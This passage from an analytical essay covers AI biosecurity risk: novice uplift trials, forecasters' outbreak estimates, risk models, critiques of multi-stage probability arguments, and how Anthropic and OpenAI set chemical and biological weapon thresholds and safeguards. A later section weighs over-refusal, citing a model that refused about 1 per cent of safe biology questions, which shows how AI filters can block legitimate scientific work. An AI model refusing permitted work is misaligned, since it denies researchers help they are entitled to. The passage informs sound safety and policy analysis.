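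In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a new automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. People request experiments in ordinary language, and AI agents plan them and run the instruments. Someone using it needs much less skill than the participants in Active Site's trial needed. But people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, and dealt with some of the equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals, and the scientists did not test what a novice could do with the system.

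OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, includes a simulated test of the same idea. According to passages quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the research group Sequitur asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out a harmless project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, all without further guidance after it started. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility.

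This test covers much more of the work than an exam does, and it requires the model to make decisions in sequence, which LabBench found to be a weakness. But it assumes that materials and equipment are available, and a simulation can include only the failures its designers thought of. A high score would be worrying mainly if an AI controlled an automated laboratory, or if a group already had one, and would be little evidence of what a beginner working by hand could do. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be concerning.

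Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models improve, and thinks it could extend the method to people with more training, such as PhD students. The 2025 internet group gives it a baseline that earlier researchers did not have. If it keeps the same core tasks and recruits novices again, it will need several hundred people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

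## From a trial result to the probability of a catastrophe

Active Site counted how many novices finished three laboratory tasks, but governments want to know how likely a catastrophe is, which no experiment can measure directly. Someone has to judge how much a novice's skill matters when an attacker also needs intent, materials, secrecy and weak defences. Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to put that judgement into numbers before and after they learned the trial's result.

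### Forecasts before and after the trial

The 77 forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They first predicted what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Success with the internet alone | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
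| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do and greatly overestimated how much AI would help them. The virologists' percentages were the furthest from the result, perhaps because people who have done the work for years forget how hard it is at first. But the virologists were closer than the superforecasters on the effect of AI. They expected it to raise the success rate by only about a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double the rate. The groups were also small enough that luck could explain part of the ranking.

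The forecasters then estimated the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents as well as terrorism. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter said 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

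Three months later, 65 of them answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

Such a small change is reasonable, because the trial was about novices using the models of mid-2025, while the question was about anyone who might cause an outbreak in 2028. It is also unclear how much of the change the trial caused, because the survey had no comparison group of forecasters who did not learn the result. The second set of forecasts was much less spread out than the first, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since the forecasters had seen one another's answers and people tend to move towards the answers they see.

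An earlier study by the institute shows how unstable these judgements can be. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, but at 1.5 per cent if an AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect an AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the time the institute published the study.

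If people had applied that forecast consistently, their estimate of the risk would have risen to about 1.5 per cent. But the 77 forecasters the institute surveyed after o3's result again gave a median of 0.3 per cent. The two panels were different, which may explain some of the gap. People may also have assumed that a model with such a score would have many other dangerous abilities, then changed their minds about the exam when a real model passed it. Forecasters evidently do not predict well how an advance in AI will change their beliefs.

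In 2025, the experts' median forecast was 1.25 per cent when they assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, slightly less than their median for the exam score. This is also odd, because half of all non-experts acquiring that ability ought to be far more alarming than a model doing well in an exam. The forecasts show that experts think AI could raise the risk several times over, but they are too rough to rank one danger above another.

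The experts' median estimate fell from 1.25 back to 0.4 per cent when they assumed that AI companies stopped users from getting round their models' safeguards and that the law required companies that make genetic material to check customers and orders. In their estimates, most of the added risk therefore depended on the failure of defences, the last of the seven requirements.

### Why five times the skill is not five times the risk

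Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of an outbreak given different imagined results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. In each imagined result, 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent if the AI group did no better, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded, and 1.3 per cent if half of them did.

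A simple formula comes close to all three answers:

risk = a + b × u

Here u is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, b is the risk that each unit of u adds, and a is the risk that does not depend on novices' skill. With u = 1 the risk is 0.3 per cent, so a + b = 0.3. With u = 5 it is 0.7 per cent, so a + 5b = 0.7. These equations give a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. For a tenfold increase in success, the formula gives a risk of 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2 per cent, close to the forecasters' 1.3.

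On this reading, sources such as laboratory accidents, trained biologists and governments account for 0.2 percentage points of the risk without any uplift, and novices account for the other 0.1. If novices become five times as successful, their contribution rises to 0.5 and the rest stays at 0.2, so the total slightly more than doubles, from 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

The total risk rises by less than the novices' part of it because the total also includes people who already had the skill that novices lacked. Novices still need intent, materials and a means of delivery, which keeps their part of the risk small but does not stop it from growing in proportion. If an attacker's chance of success is the product of several probabilities and one of them rises fivefold while the others stay the same, the product also rises fivefold.

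The formula describes a set of medians and may not describe how any individual forecaster reasoned. Suppose three people forecast 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 per cent if AI gives no uplift. Told to assume a fivefold uplift, the first raises their forecast to 0.7 per cent and the other two change nothing. The median rises from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, as it did in the survey, although two of the three think uplift is irrelevant and the third thinks it multiplies the risk by seven. The survey's medians are also not fully consistent with each other. After forecasters learned the real result, their median forecast was 0.2 per cent overall but 0.3 per cent on the assumption that the next trial would also find no uplift, which should be the most reassuring case. Rounding or a difference in who answered could explain this.

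Forecasters did not expect a large uplift soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 per cent for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent for one in 2030. If the internet group is at 5 per cent, the formula gives outbreak risks of 0.34 and 0.42 per cent. But forecasters have expected too much from AI in laboratory biology and too little in biology exams.

Luca Righetti, who helped to lead the novice trial, built a more detailed model for GovAI in 2025. It covers individuals and groups of up to five who try to cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. For each kind of person, such as science graduates or biologists with doctorates, the model combines the number of people, the share able to do it, the share whom nobody would stop and the share who would try in a given year. It then accounts for the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the likely number of deaths.

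Righetti estimated what would happen if AI gave another 10 per cent of science graduates the necessary laboratory skill and also helped them write satisfactory plans, with no new safeguards in place. The number of capable people rose from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. Expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, rose from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The estimated chance of an epidemic with AI is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 0.15 to 13 per cent. Eleven reviewers gave similar but somewhat lower estimates, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been.

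The most useful result is that expected deaths rise much more when the graduates' laboratory success and their willingness to attempt an attack increase together than when only one does. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only laboratory success rises, to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only willingness rises, to one person in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A trial that measures skill cannot show whether easier attacks would also tempt more people to try. Righetti thinks they plausibly would, and guesses that the share of graduates willing to try would double.

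Probability alone also doesn't reflect changes in how bad the event would be. In a further scenario, AI or other technology helped to identify a more dangerous virus as well. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose only slightly further, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths reached 52,000, mainly because Righetti assumed each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

### Multiplying the requirements

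A sceptic who looks at the seven requirements may reason that each is hard, so meeting all seven must be nearly impossible. The rule behind this reasoning is correct. The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given that the first has happened, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. For three requirements A, B and C:

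P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If each of seven requirements has a 50 per cent chance of being met, and they are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the others, the chance of meeting all seven is 0.5 to the seventh power, or about 0.8 per cent.

The most common mistake is to multiply the average chances of passing each step, instead of the chances of passing each step given that the group has passed the earlier ones. Suppose that one group in five is highly capable and passes each of seven steps with probability 0.9, while the others pass each step with probability 0.4. The average chance per step is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁷, or about 0.78 per cent. But a capable group passes all seven steps 47.8 per cent of the time, and a weak one 0.16 per cent of the time. The overall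 chance is therefore 0.2 × 47.8 + 0.8 × 0.16, or 9.7 per cent, about twelve times as high.

The difference arises because each success makes it more likely that the group is capable. Before the first step, a group picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of being capable. After six successes, that chance is 97 per cent, and the probability of passing the seventh step is 0.89 instead of 0.5. In the novice trial, people who succeeded at one of the hard tasks tended to succeed at the other, which is a mild example of the same effect.

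Requirements can also work against one another, which makes the probability of meeting all of them lower than the product of their separate probabilities. If Amodei is right that people able to kill on a large scale tend not to want to, the chance that one person has both the ability and the desire is lower than that product. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders could have hired more skilled people only by risking their secrecy. An estimate that assumes independence may therefore be too high or too low, and whoever makes it has to argue for one or the other.

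### Adding stages and adding routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, rejects this style of calculation. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety, illustrates the argument with a failed forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him at most an even chance at each, which multiplies to about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets implied 75 per cent.

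Arbital criticises Silver's estimates for the later stages, though it accepts that a low overall forecast might have been right in advance. One surprising nomination does not refute a 2 per cent forecast. But someone who had already passed four stages was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so his chances of passing the fifth and sixth should have been well above a half. People find it hard to revise their beliefs that far when the earlier successes are only hypothetical. Some stages also turn out to be unnecessary. Trump collected enough delegates to avoid the contested party convention that Silver had counted as the last stage.

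The article also points out that people avoid extreme probabilities and give middling ones, so a longer list of requirements produces a smaller estimate whatever the truth is. Suppose the seven requirements are each given a probability of 0.5, for a total of 0.8 per cent, and each is then split into two steps. To keep the total the same, each step would need a probability of about 0.71. If people say 0.5 again, the total drops to 0.006 per cent, although the actual risk hasn't changed. A motivated sceptic can therefore keep lowering the estimate by adding steps.

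The product rule is a theorem, and every fault in Arbital's list is a fault in the numbers that people put into it. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he calls the method "doomed" and recommends never using it. Refusing to list the requirements would also make it easier to forget one, as people do when they treat a weapon's design as a finished weapon. It is better to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that every earlier step has succeeded, and to combine steps that depend on the same skill.

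The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* that anyone who wants an event to look likely can list many separate ways for it to happen and slightly overestimate each. Suppose someone names ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 1 per cent chance, for a total of about 10 per cent. If the true figure for each is 0.1 per cent, the total should be about 1 per cent. Each guess sounds modest, and hardly anyone can tell 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent by intuition.

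TFD notes that people rarely write this sum down. They usually say that there are many routes to disaster and let the listener assume that one of them must work. Additional real routes raise the total, but a route adds little to the case for alarm until someone has said who would take it and how that actor would meet each requirement. Two descriptions of the same attack count as one route.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

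The example with capable and weak groups leaves open which kind of attacker is the bigger danger when weak ones are far more numerous. To address this, *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) mathematically models the chain from an actor's intent to a biological event. An actor has to pass a number of independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the very weak, close to one for the very strong, and changes fastest in between. In the model, power follows a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

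Under the model, if an event did occur, a strong actor would most likely be responsible, even though weak actors are far more common. This is because a small disadvantage compounds with each step. With fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that 10,000 weak actors and ten strong ones all make an attempt, and that weak actors pass each step with probability 0.2 and strong ones with probability 0.9.

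| Number of steps | Expected successes among 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes among 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.13 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |

The danger from an AI system therefore depends on whether it makes a single step easier, helps a little with all of them, or removes some altogether. Raising the weak actors' chance from 0.2 to 0.3 at one of seven steps increases their expected successes by half. Raising it at all seven increases them about seventeenfold, from 0.13 to 2.2. An adviser that helps with every step could therefore be much more dangerous than its effect in any single test suggests. The table also shows why automated laboratories would be a bigger change than better advice if they let people skip practical steps.

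Sandberg and Nelson also found mathematically that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one (the limiting step) limits an actor most. This implies that defenders gain most by making at least one step very hard and difficult to bypass.

The model's table assumes that every actor attempts an attack, although governments mostly have no wish to. Even so, the model is a reason not to treat the novice trial as a measure of the whole danger. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* reports that Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since complained that the field is "overly focused" on the lone terrorist with a virus and neglects governments and terrorist groups. Most published trials study the actors who are least likely to succeed in this model.

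### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very unlikely disasters this condition can matter more than anything in the calculation. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

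Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader allows only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

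Ord and colleagues applied this to a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists had calculated, in an argument of around 30 steps, that the chance of it destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. A mistake would make the figure of two in a billion unreliable, but it would not mean that the accelerator would destroy the Earth.

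The argument turned out to have a gap. It took the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Two researchers corrected for this in 2005, after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their new estimate was below one in a trillion, so finding an error does not always raise the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues also cite an American nuclear test in 1954 that released 15 megatons. Its designers had expected four to eight because their model left out an important reaction.

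Ord and colleagues agree that uncertainty about an argument could, in general, lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. A forecast of 0.3 per cent is a less extreme case. Suppose the reasoning behind it has a one in ten chance of being wrong. The estimate rises to about 0.5 per cent if the true risk would then be 2 per cent, and falls to 0.27 per cent if the true risk would then be zero.

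The correction is larger for someone who multiplies seven even chances and gets 0.8 per cent. Suppose they allow a one in five chance that attackers differ as much as the capable and weak groups did, in which case the right answer is 9.7 per cent. Their combined estimate is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 9.7, or about 2.6 per cent. That is about three times the original number, and most of it comes from a possibility they consider unlikely.

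Ord and colleagues recommend making several independent arguments for the same conclusion, because it would lose its support only if all of them failed. They also suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller and more common events. Righetti's model allows a rough check, because it assumes that about one attack in five would start an epidemic. A 0.15 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic therefore implies an attack about once every 130 years, and a 1.05 per cent chance implies one about every 19 years. Attacks that didn't start an epidemic, and arrests of people who had attempted one, would provide evidence about the model long before an epidemic did, though even this evidence would accumulate slowly.

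### Whether governments should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard numerical estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI. They see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

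Personal judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

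A good record on other questions does not show whose estimate of a rare catastrophe to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better, so someone could exaggerate the risk of every rare disaster for a whole career without detection.

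Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government restricting what people may do, for instance by banning open models, owes those people reasons they could accept. In their view, an unexplained probability is not such a reason, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. They accept some kinds of forecasting, and consider forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects more useful because these can soon be checked against events.

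Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities can help policymakers even with unusual events of this kind. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of her article, she argues that they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. The first argument holds for AI progress, where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts, but it is much weaker for rare disasters, because forecasts of them are hard to score.

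Aryeh Englander's reply, posted under the essay on AI Snake Oil, is harder to answer. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how can the two be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger? They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but Englander wanted policies that also help if the risk is high. A government that declines to act is also making a decision, which makes sense only if the danger is small enough. It relies on that assumption even if it never states a probability.

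The case against using probabilities is weaker for epidemics than for extinction. Forecasters can draw comparisons with natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and a few biological attacks, and trials can test parts of the chain. But the forecasts are still hard to score. If no outbreak happens in 2028, a forecaster who said 1 per cent and another who said 0.005 per cent will both look right.

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a die on which someone has seen only three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the evidence guarantees a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the guaranteed share "belief" and the largest possible share "plausibility", and the gap between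 them represents ignorance.

Two experts who both say 25 per cent may therefore mean different things. One may have strong evidence that the risk is 25 per cent, while the other has almost no evidence and judges the little there is to be three to one against the outcome. Lohn would have policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. The answers could help to explain why some of the 77 forecasters said 0.005 per cent and others 1 per cent. The forecasters might disagree about the evidence, or they might agree that there is hardly any and make different assumptions where it is lacking.

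Lohn acknowledges that these measures have their own problems. People have had less practice giving them than giving probabilities, and experts' views can be combined in several ways. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe, and each assigns the rest of their certainty to there being none. The combined plausibility of a catastrophe is about 4 per cent under one standard rule and 32 per cent under another. Choosing between the rules means deciding whether the experts' disagreement is a sign of ignorance.

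## How AI companies decide that a model is dangerous

An AI company has to decide before each release whether a model needs stronger safeguards, often within a few weeks, whereas governments can take years to decide whether a forecast of 0.3 per cent deserves action. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model. It did so because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

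In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing new models against capability thresholds and strengthening its safeguards when a model reaches one. The safeguards it chose for Opus 4, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), are mainly meant to stop attackers "with relatively modest resources and expertise", as Anthropic said when it rewrote the policy in 2026. Filters check questions and answers in real time, staff vet customers who ask for exemptions, and tighter security protects the model's weights from theft.

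Anthropic could clear earlier models because they did badly on its tests. Opus 4 did too well for Anthropic to clear it the same way, but its results did not prove that it was dangerous.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons, set out in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a bachelor's degree in science, obtain and use a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could do the whole job without recruiting one.

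Both thresholds specify an actor, as a testable claim should. CB-1 resembles Karnofsky's first tripwire, which describes a college-educated attacker. CB-2 describes a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which has money and staff but not the right experts.

The September 2026 card covers one model in two versions. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has filters that block risky biology work. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

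Anthropic's conclusion about CB-1 is less firm than its summary suggests. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model has this ability. In the detailed chapter, it writes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold, that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing, and that the new model is generally more capable. It interprets its test results as showing only that the model "may cross" the threshold. Someone who reads only the summary could miss that the judgment is a precaution.

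The judgement on CB-2 rests mostly on the opinions of people who worked with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist would notice. The three chemistry experts disagreed about its help, which two rated as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and the third rated zero. In an exercise on protecting crops, graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant-disease specialists when both had the model's help. CB-2 is about replacing expertise in this way, but the specialists still noticed problems that the model had missed.

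Most of these people used an early version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that its faults were somewhat worse than those of the finished model. If so, the tests understated the finished model's capabilities. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence. Although the model had not reached CB-2, the company restricted it more tightly than weaker models such as Claude Opus 5 because it was so advanced in biology.

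Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026 and again fell short of CB-2. In his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. According to the passages he quotes, no plan produced in Anthropic's latest exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. He doubts that this method will give advance warning of a sudden improvement. It could also miss a large improvement made in small steps.

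### How the threshold for new weapons changed

Until May 2026, a model reached Anthropic's threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Anthropic then changed the test to whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic (2026) dates the revision to May 26 in its log of policy changes and says it was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

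Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first in a regular series covering all its models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors produce new weapons. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It called its judgement on CB-2 much less clear than for previous models, but still placed Mythos 5 below the threshold. Anthropic had changed the threshold's definition about a month earlier, and Mythos 5 would probably have met the old one.

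There is a good case for the new definition, because "significantly help" is vague enough that an excellent search engine might qualify. The new test is whether a model removes the limiting step, which is the right test if a shortage of experts is what stops such groups. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries about considering only that route. Sandberg and Nelson's point about small gains at every step supports him, since an AI that saved experts time throughout a project could make an attack more likely without replacing any world-leading specialist.

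The change probably made little difference to the safeguards on Mythos 5. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections for any model that reaches its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever competitors do. Mythos 5 already had those protections and some extra restrictions. The change did more damage to the idea that a threshold is a promise, because Anthropic could move this one shortly before it became inconvenient.

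### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023 and rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. Under its April 2025 definitions, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. The fixed year, like Karnofsky's, keeps the baseline from rising as tools improve. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human help.

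| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Judgement on its newest model covered here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training | CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons | Mythos 5.2: below CB-2 |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help with known threats for people with basic relevant training | Critical: enabling experts to create new threats, or doing the whole job without people | GPT-6.2 Astra: High |

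In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the company was "treating" its new models as High in biology and chemistry. This wording commits OpenAI to safeguards without asserting that the models have reached that level. In November, OpenAI was more definite, determining that GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion Sol "meet" the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for High and Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that results fell slightly on the High tests and improved slightly on the Critical ones. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't sure.

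OpenAI is also trying out tests of scientific creativity, a quality that Anthropic's experts found lacking in Mythos 5.1. According to passages that Turner quotes, in one test the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it has to invent new computational biology methods, because OpenAI thinks creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. Such tests could eventually make decisions about the higher thresholds depend less on a few experts' opinions. For now, OpenAI calls them exploratory, as it does the simulated laboratory project.

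A Critical rating does not prevent a release. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyberattack abilities, and by November it had determined that both GPT-6.2 models met that threshold. It released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. In practice, the thresholds at both companies affect how a model is released more than whether it is released.

### The argument for acting without proof

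The reasoning behind such decisions has four parts:

1. The harm would be extreme.
2. Tests cannot exclude that the model would contribute to it.
3. Safeguards cost less than a mistake would.
4. The company should therefore apply safeguards without waiting for proof.

Environmental law has a similar principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Without the word "cost-effective", the principle would justify almost any restriction.

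The claim about extreme harm is strongest for epidemics. Anthropic's threat model for new weapons covers damage far beyond that of COVID-19, though the company calls this scenario "inherently uncertain". The claim is weaker for known chemical weapons, because even an attack much more competent than Aum Shinrikyo's would not spread from person to person. Thresholds that combine chemical and biological weapons can make chemical weapons seem as serious a threat as biological ones.

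Tests cannot rule out that a model could contribute to mass violence, but no test could have completely ruled this out for the chatbots of 2023 or a university library either. Even the novice trial could not rule out that AI had doubled beginners' chances of success. The failure to rule it out matters only because newer models pass tests that older ones failed.

Whether safeguards cost less than a mistake depends on how likely the mistake is. Let p be the probability that an unprotected model really would give attackers the ability. Let D be the number of extra deaths to expect each year if it did, s the share of those deaths that the safeguards would prevent, and C the number of deaths the safeguards would cause each year, for instance by slowing medical research. Counting only deaths, the safeguards are worthwhile if:

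p × s × D > C

Righetti's model for GovAI provides a possible value for D. In his scenario, AI help without new safeguards increases expected deaths by about 12,000 a year. Suppose, using invented figures for the rest, that safeguards would prevent half of those deaths and cause 100 others each year. They would prevent as many deaths as they caused if p were 100 ÷ (0.5 × 12,000), or about 1.7 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, they prevent 600 deaths a year and cause 100. If p is one in a million, they prevent 0.006 deaths a year and still cause 100.

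"We cannot rule it out" is true in both cases, so the statement alone does not justify a costly safeguard. But a company does not have to show that the danger is likely. In this example a probability of 2 per cent would be enough, even though the model would probably be harmless. Many disputes about these announcements arise because one side takes "cannot rule out" to mean "likely" and the other takes it to mean "no evidence".

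Anthropic's Risk Reports give their overall ratings in words. In February the company rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new ones low "but with substantial uncertainty". Readers can use these ratings to compare risks within a report, but can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the probability is nearer to 10 per cent or one in a thousand. The ratings also describe the risk that remains after safeguards, so a model that would be dangerous without them can still get a low rating.

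### What safeguards cost biologists

False alarms most directly hinder biologists doing legitimate work. A question about how a virus behaves may come from someone developing a vaccine, but a filter can check only the question itself. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the public version of that model as passing a very broad range of biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic has since loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models, according to The Next Web, which suggests that the stricter safeguards had noticeable drawbacks.

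In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99 per cent of safe biology questions and refused 66 per cent of high-risk ones. If people asked a million safe questions and ten high-risk ones, at those rates the model would fail to answer about 10,000 safe questions, refuse about seven high-risk ones and answer the other three. It would fail to answer about 1,500 safe questions for every high-risk one it refused, because safe questions are so much more common.

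For most people, an unanswered question is a small annoyance. The effect of refusals is harder to judge for questions that could serve either a medical or a harmful purpose, because the 99 per cent figure covers only clearly safe questions. Stricter filters would catch more of the dangerous questions, and the best-performing models in SecureBio's test refuse over 90 per cent of them. If stricter filters also refuse more of the questions that could serve either purpose, working biologists would notice most.

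Companies try to reduce this problem by vetting users. Biologists can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for a version with looser restrictions, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a model for the life sciences with "trust-based access". Vetting is a sensible compromise because it takes account of who is asking. It will probably work better for a large institute than for a student or a small laboratory in a poor country. It also does little about insiders, who already have authorised access.

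On balance, the argument for filters and vetting is sound. They impose a fairly small burden, a company can reverse them, and p need not be large to justify them. Narayanan and Kapoor demand that governments justify restrictions to the people affected, but this applies less strongly to a company that limits its own product, because its customers remain free to use another. The argument would be much weaker for banning a whole class of models, which would impose a far greater burden.

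### Whether the safeguards work

The argument has a gap because it assumes that the safeguards work. If they don't, a company that applies them may release a model it should have kept back. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, contains the best public evidence on whether safeguards work.

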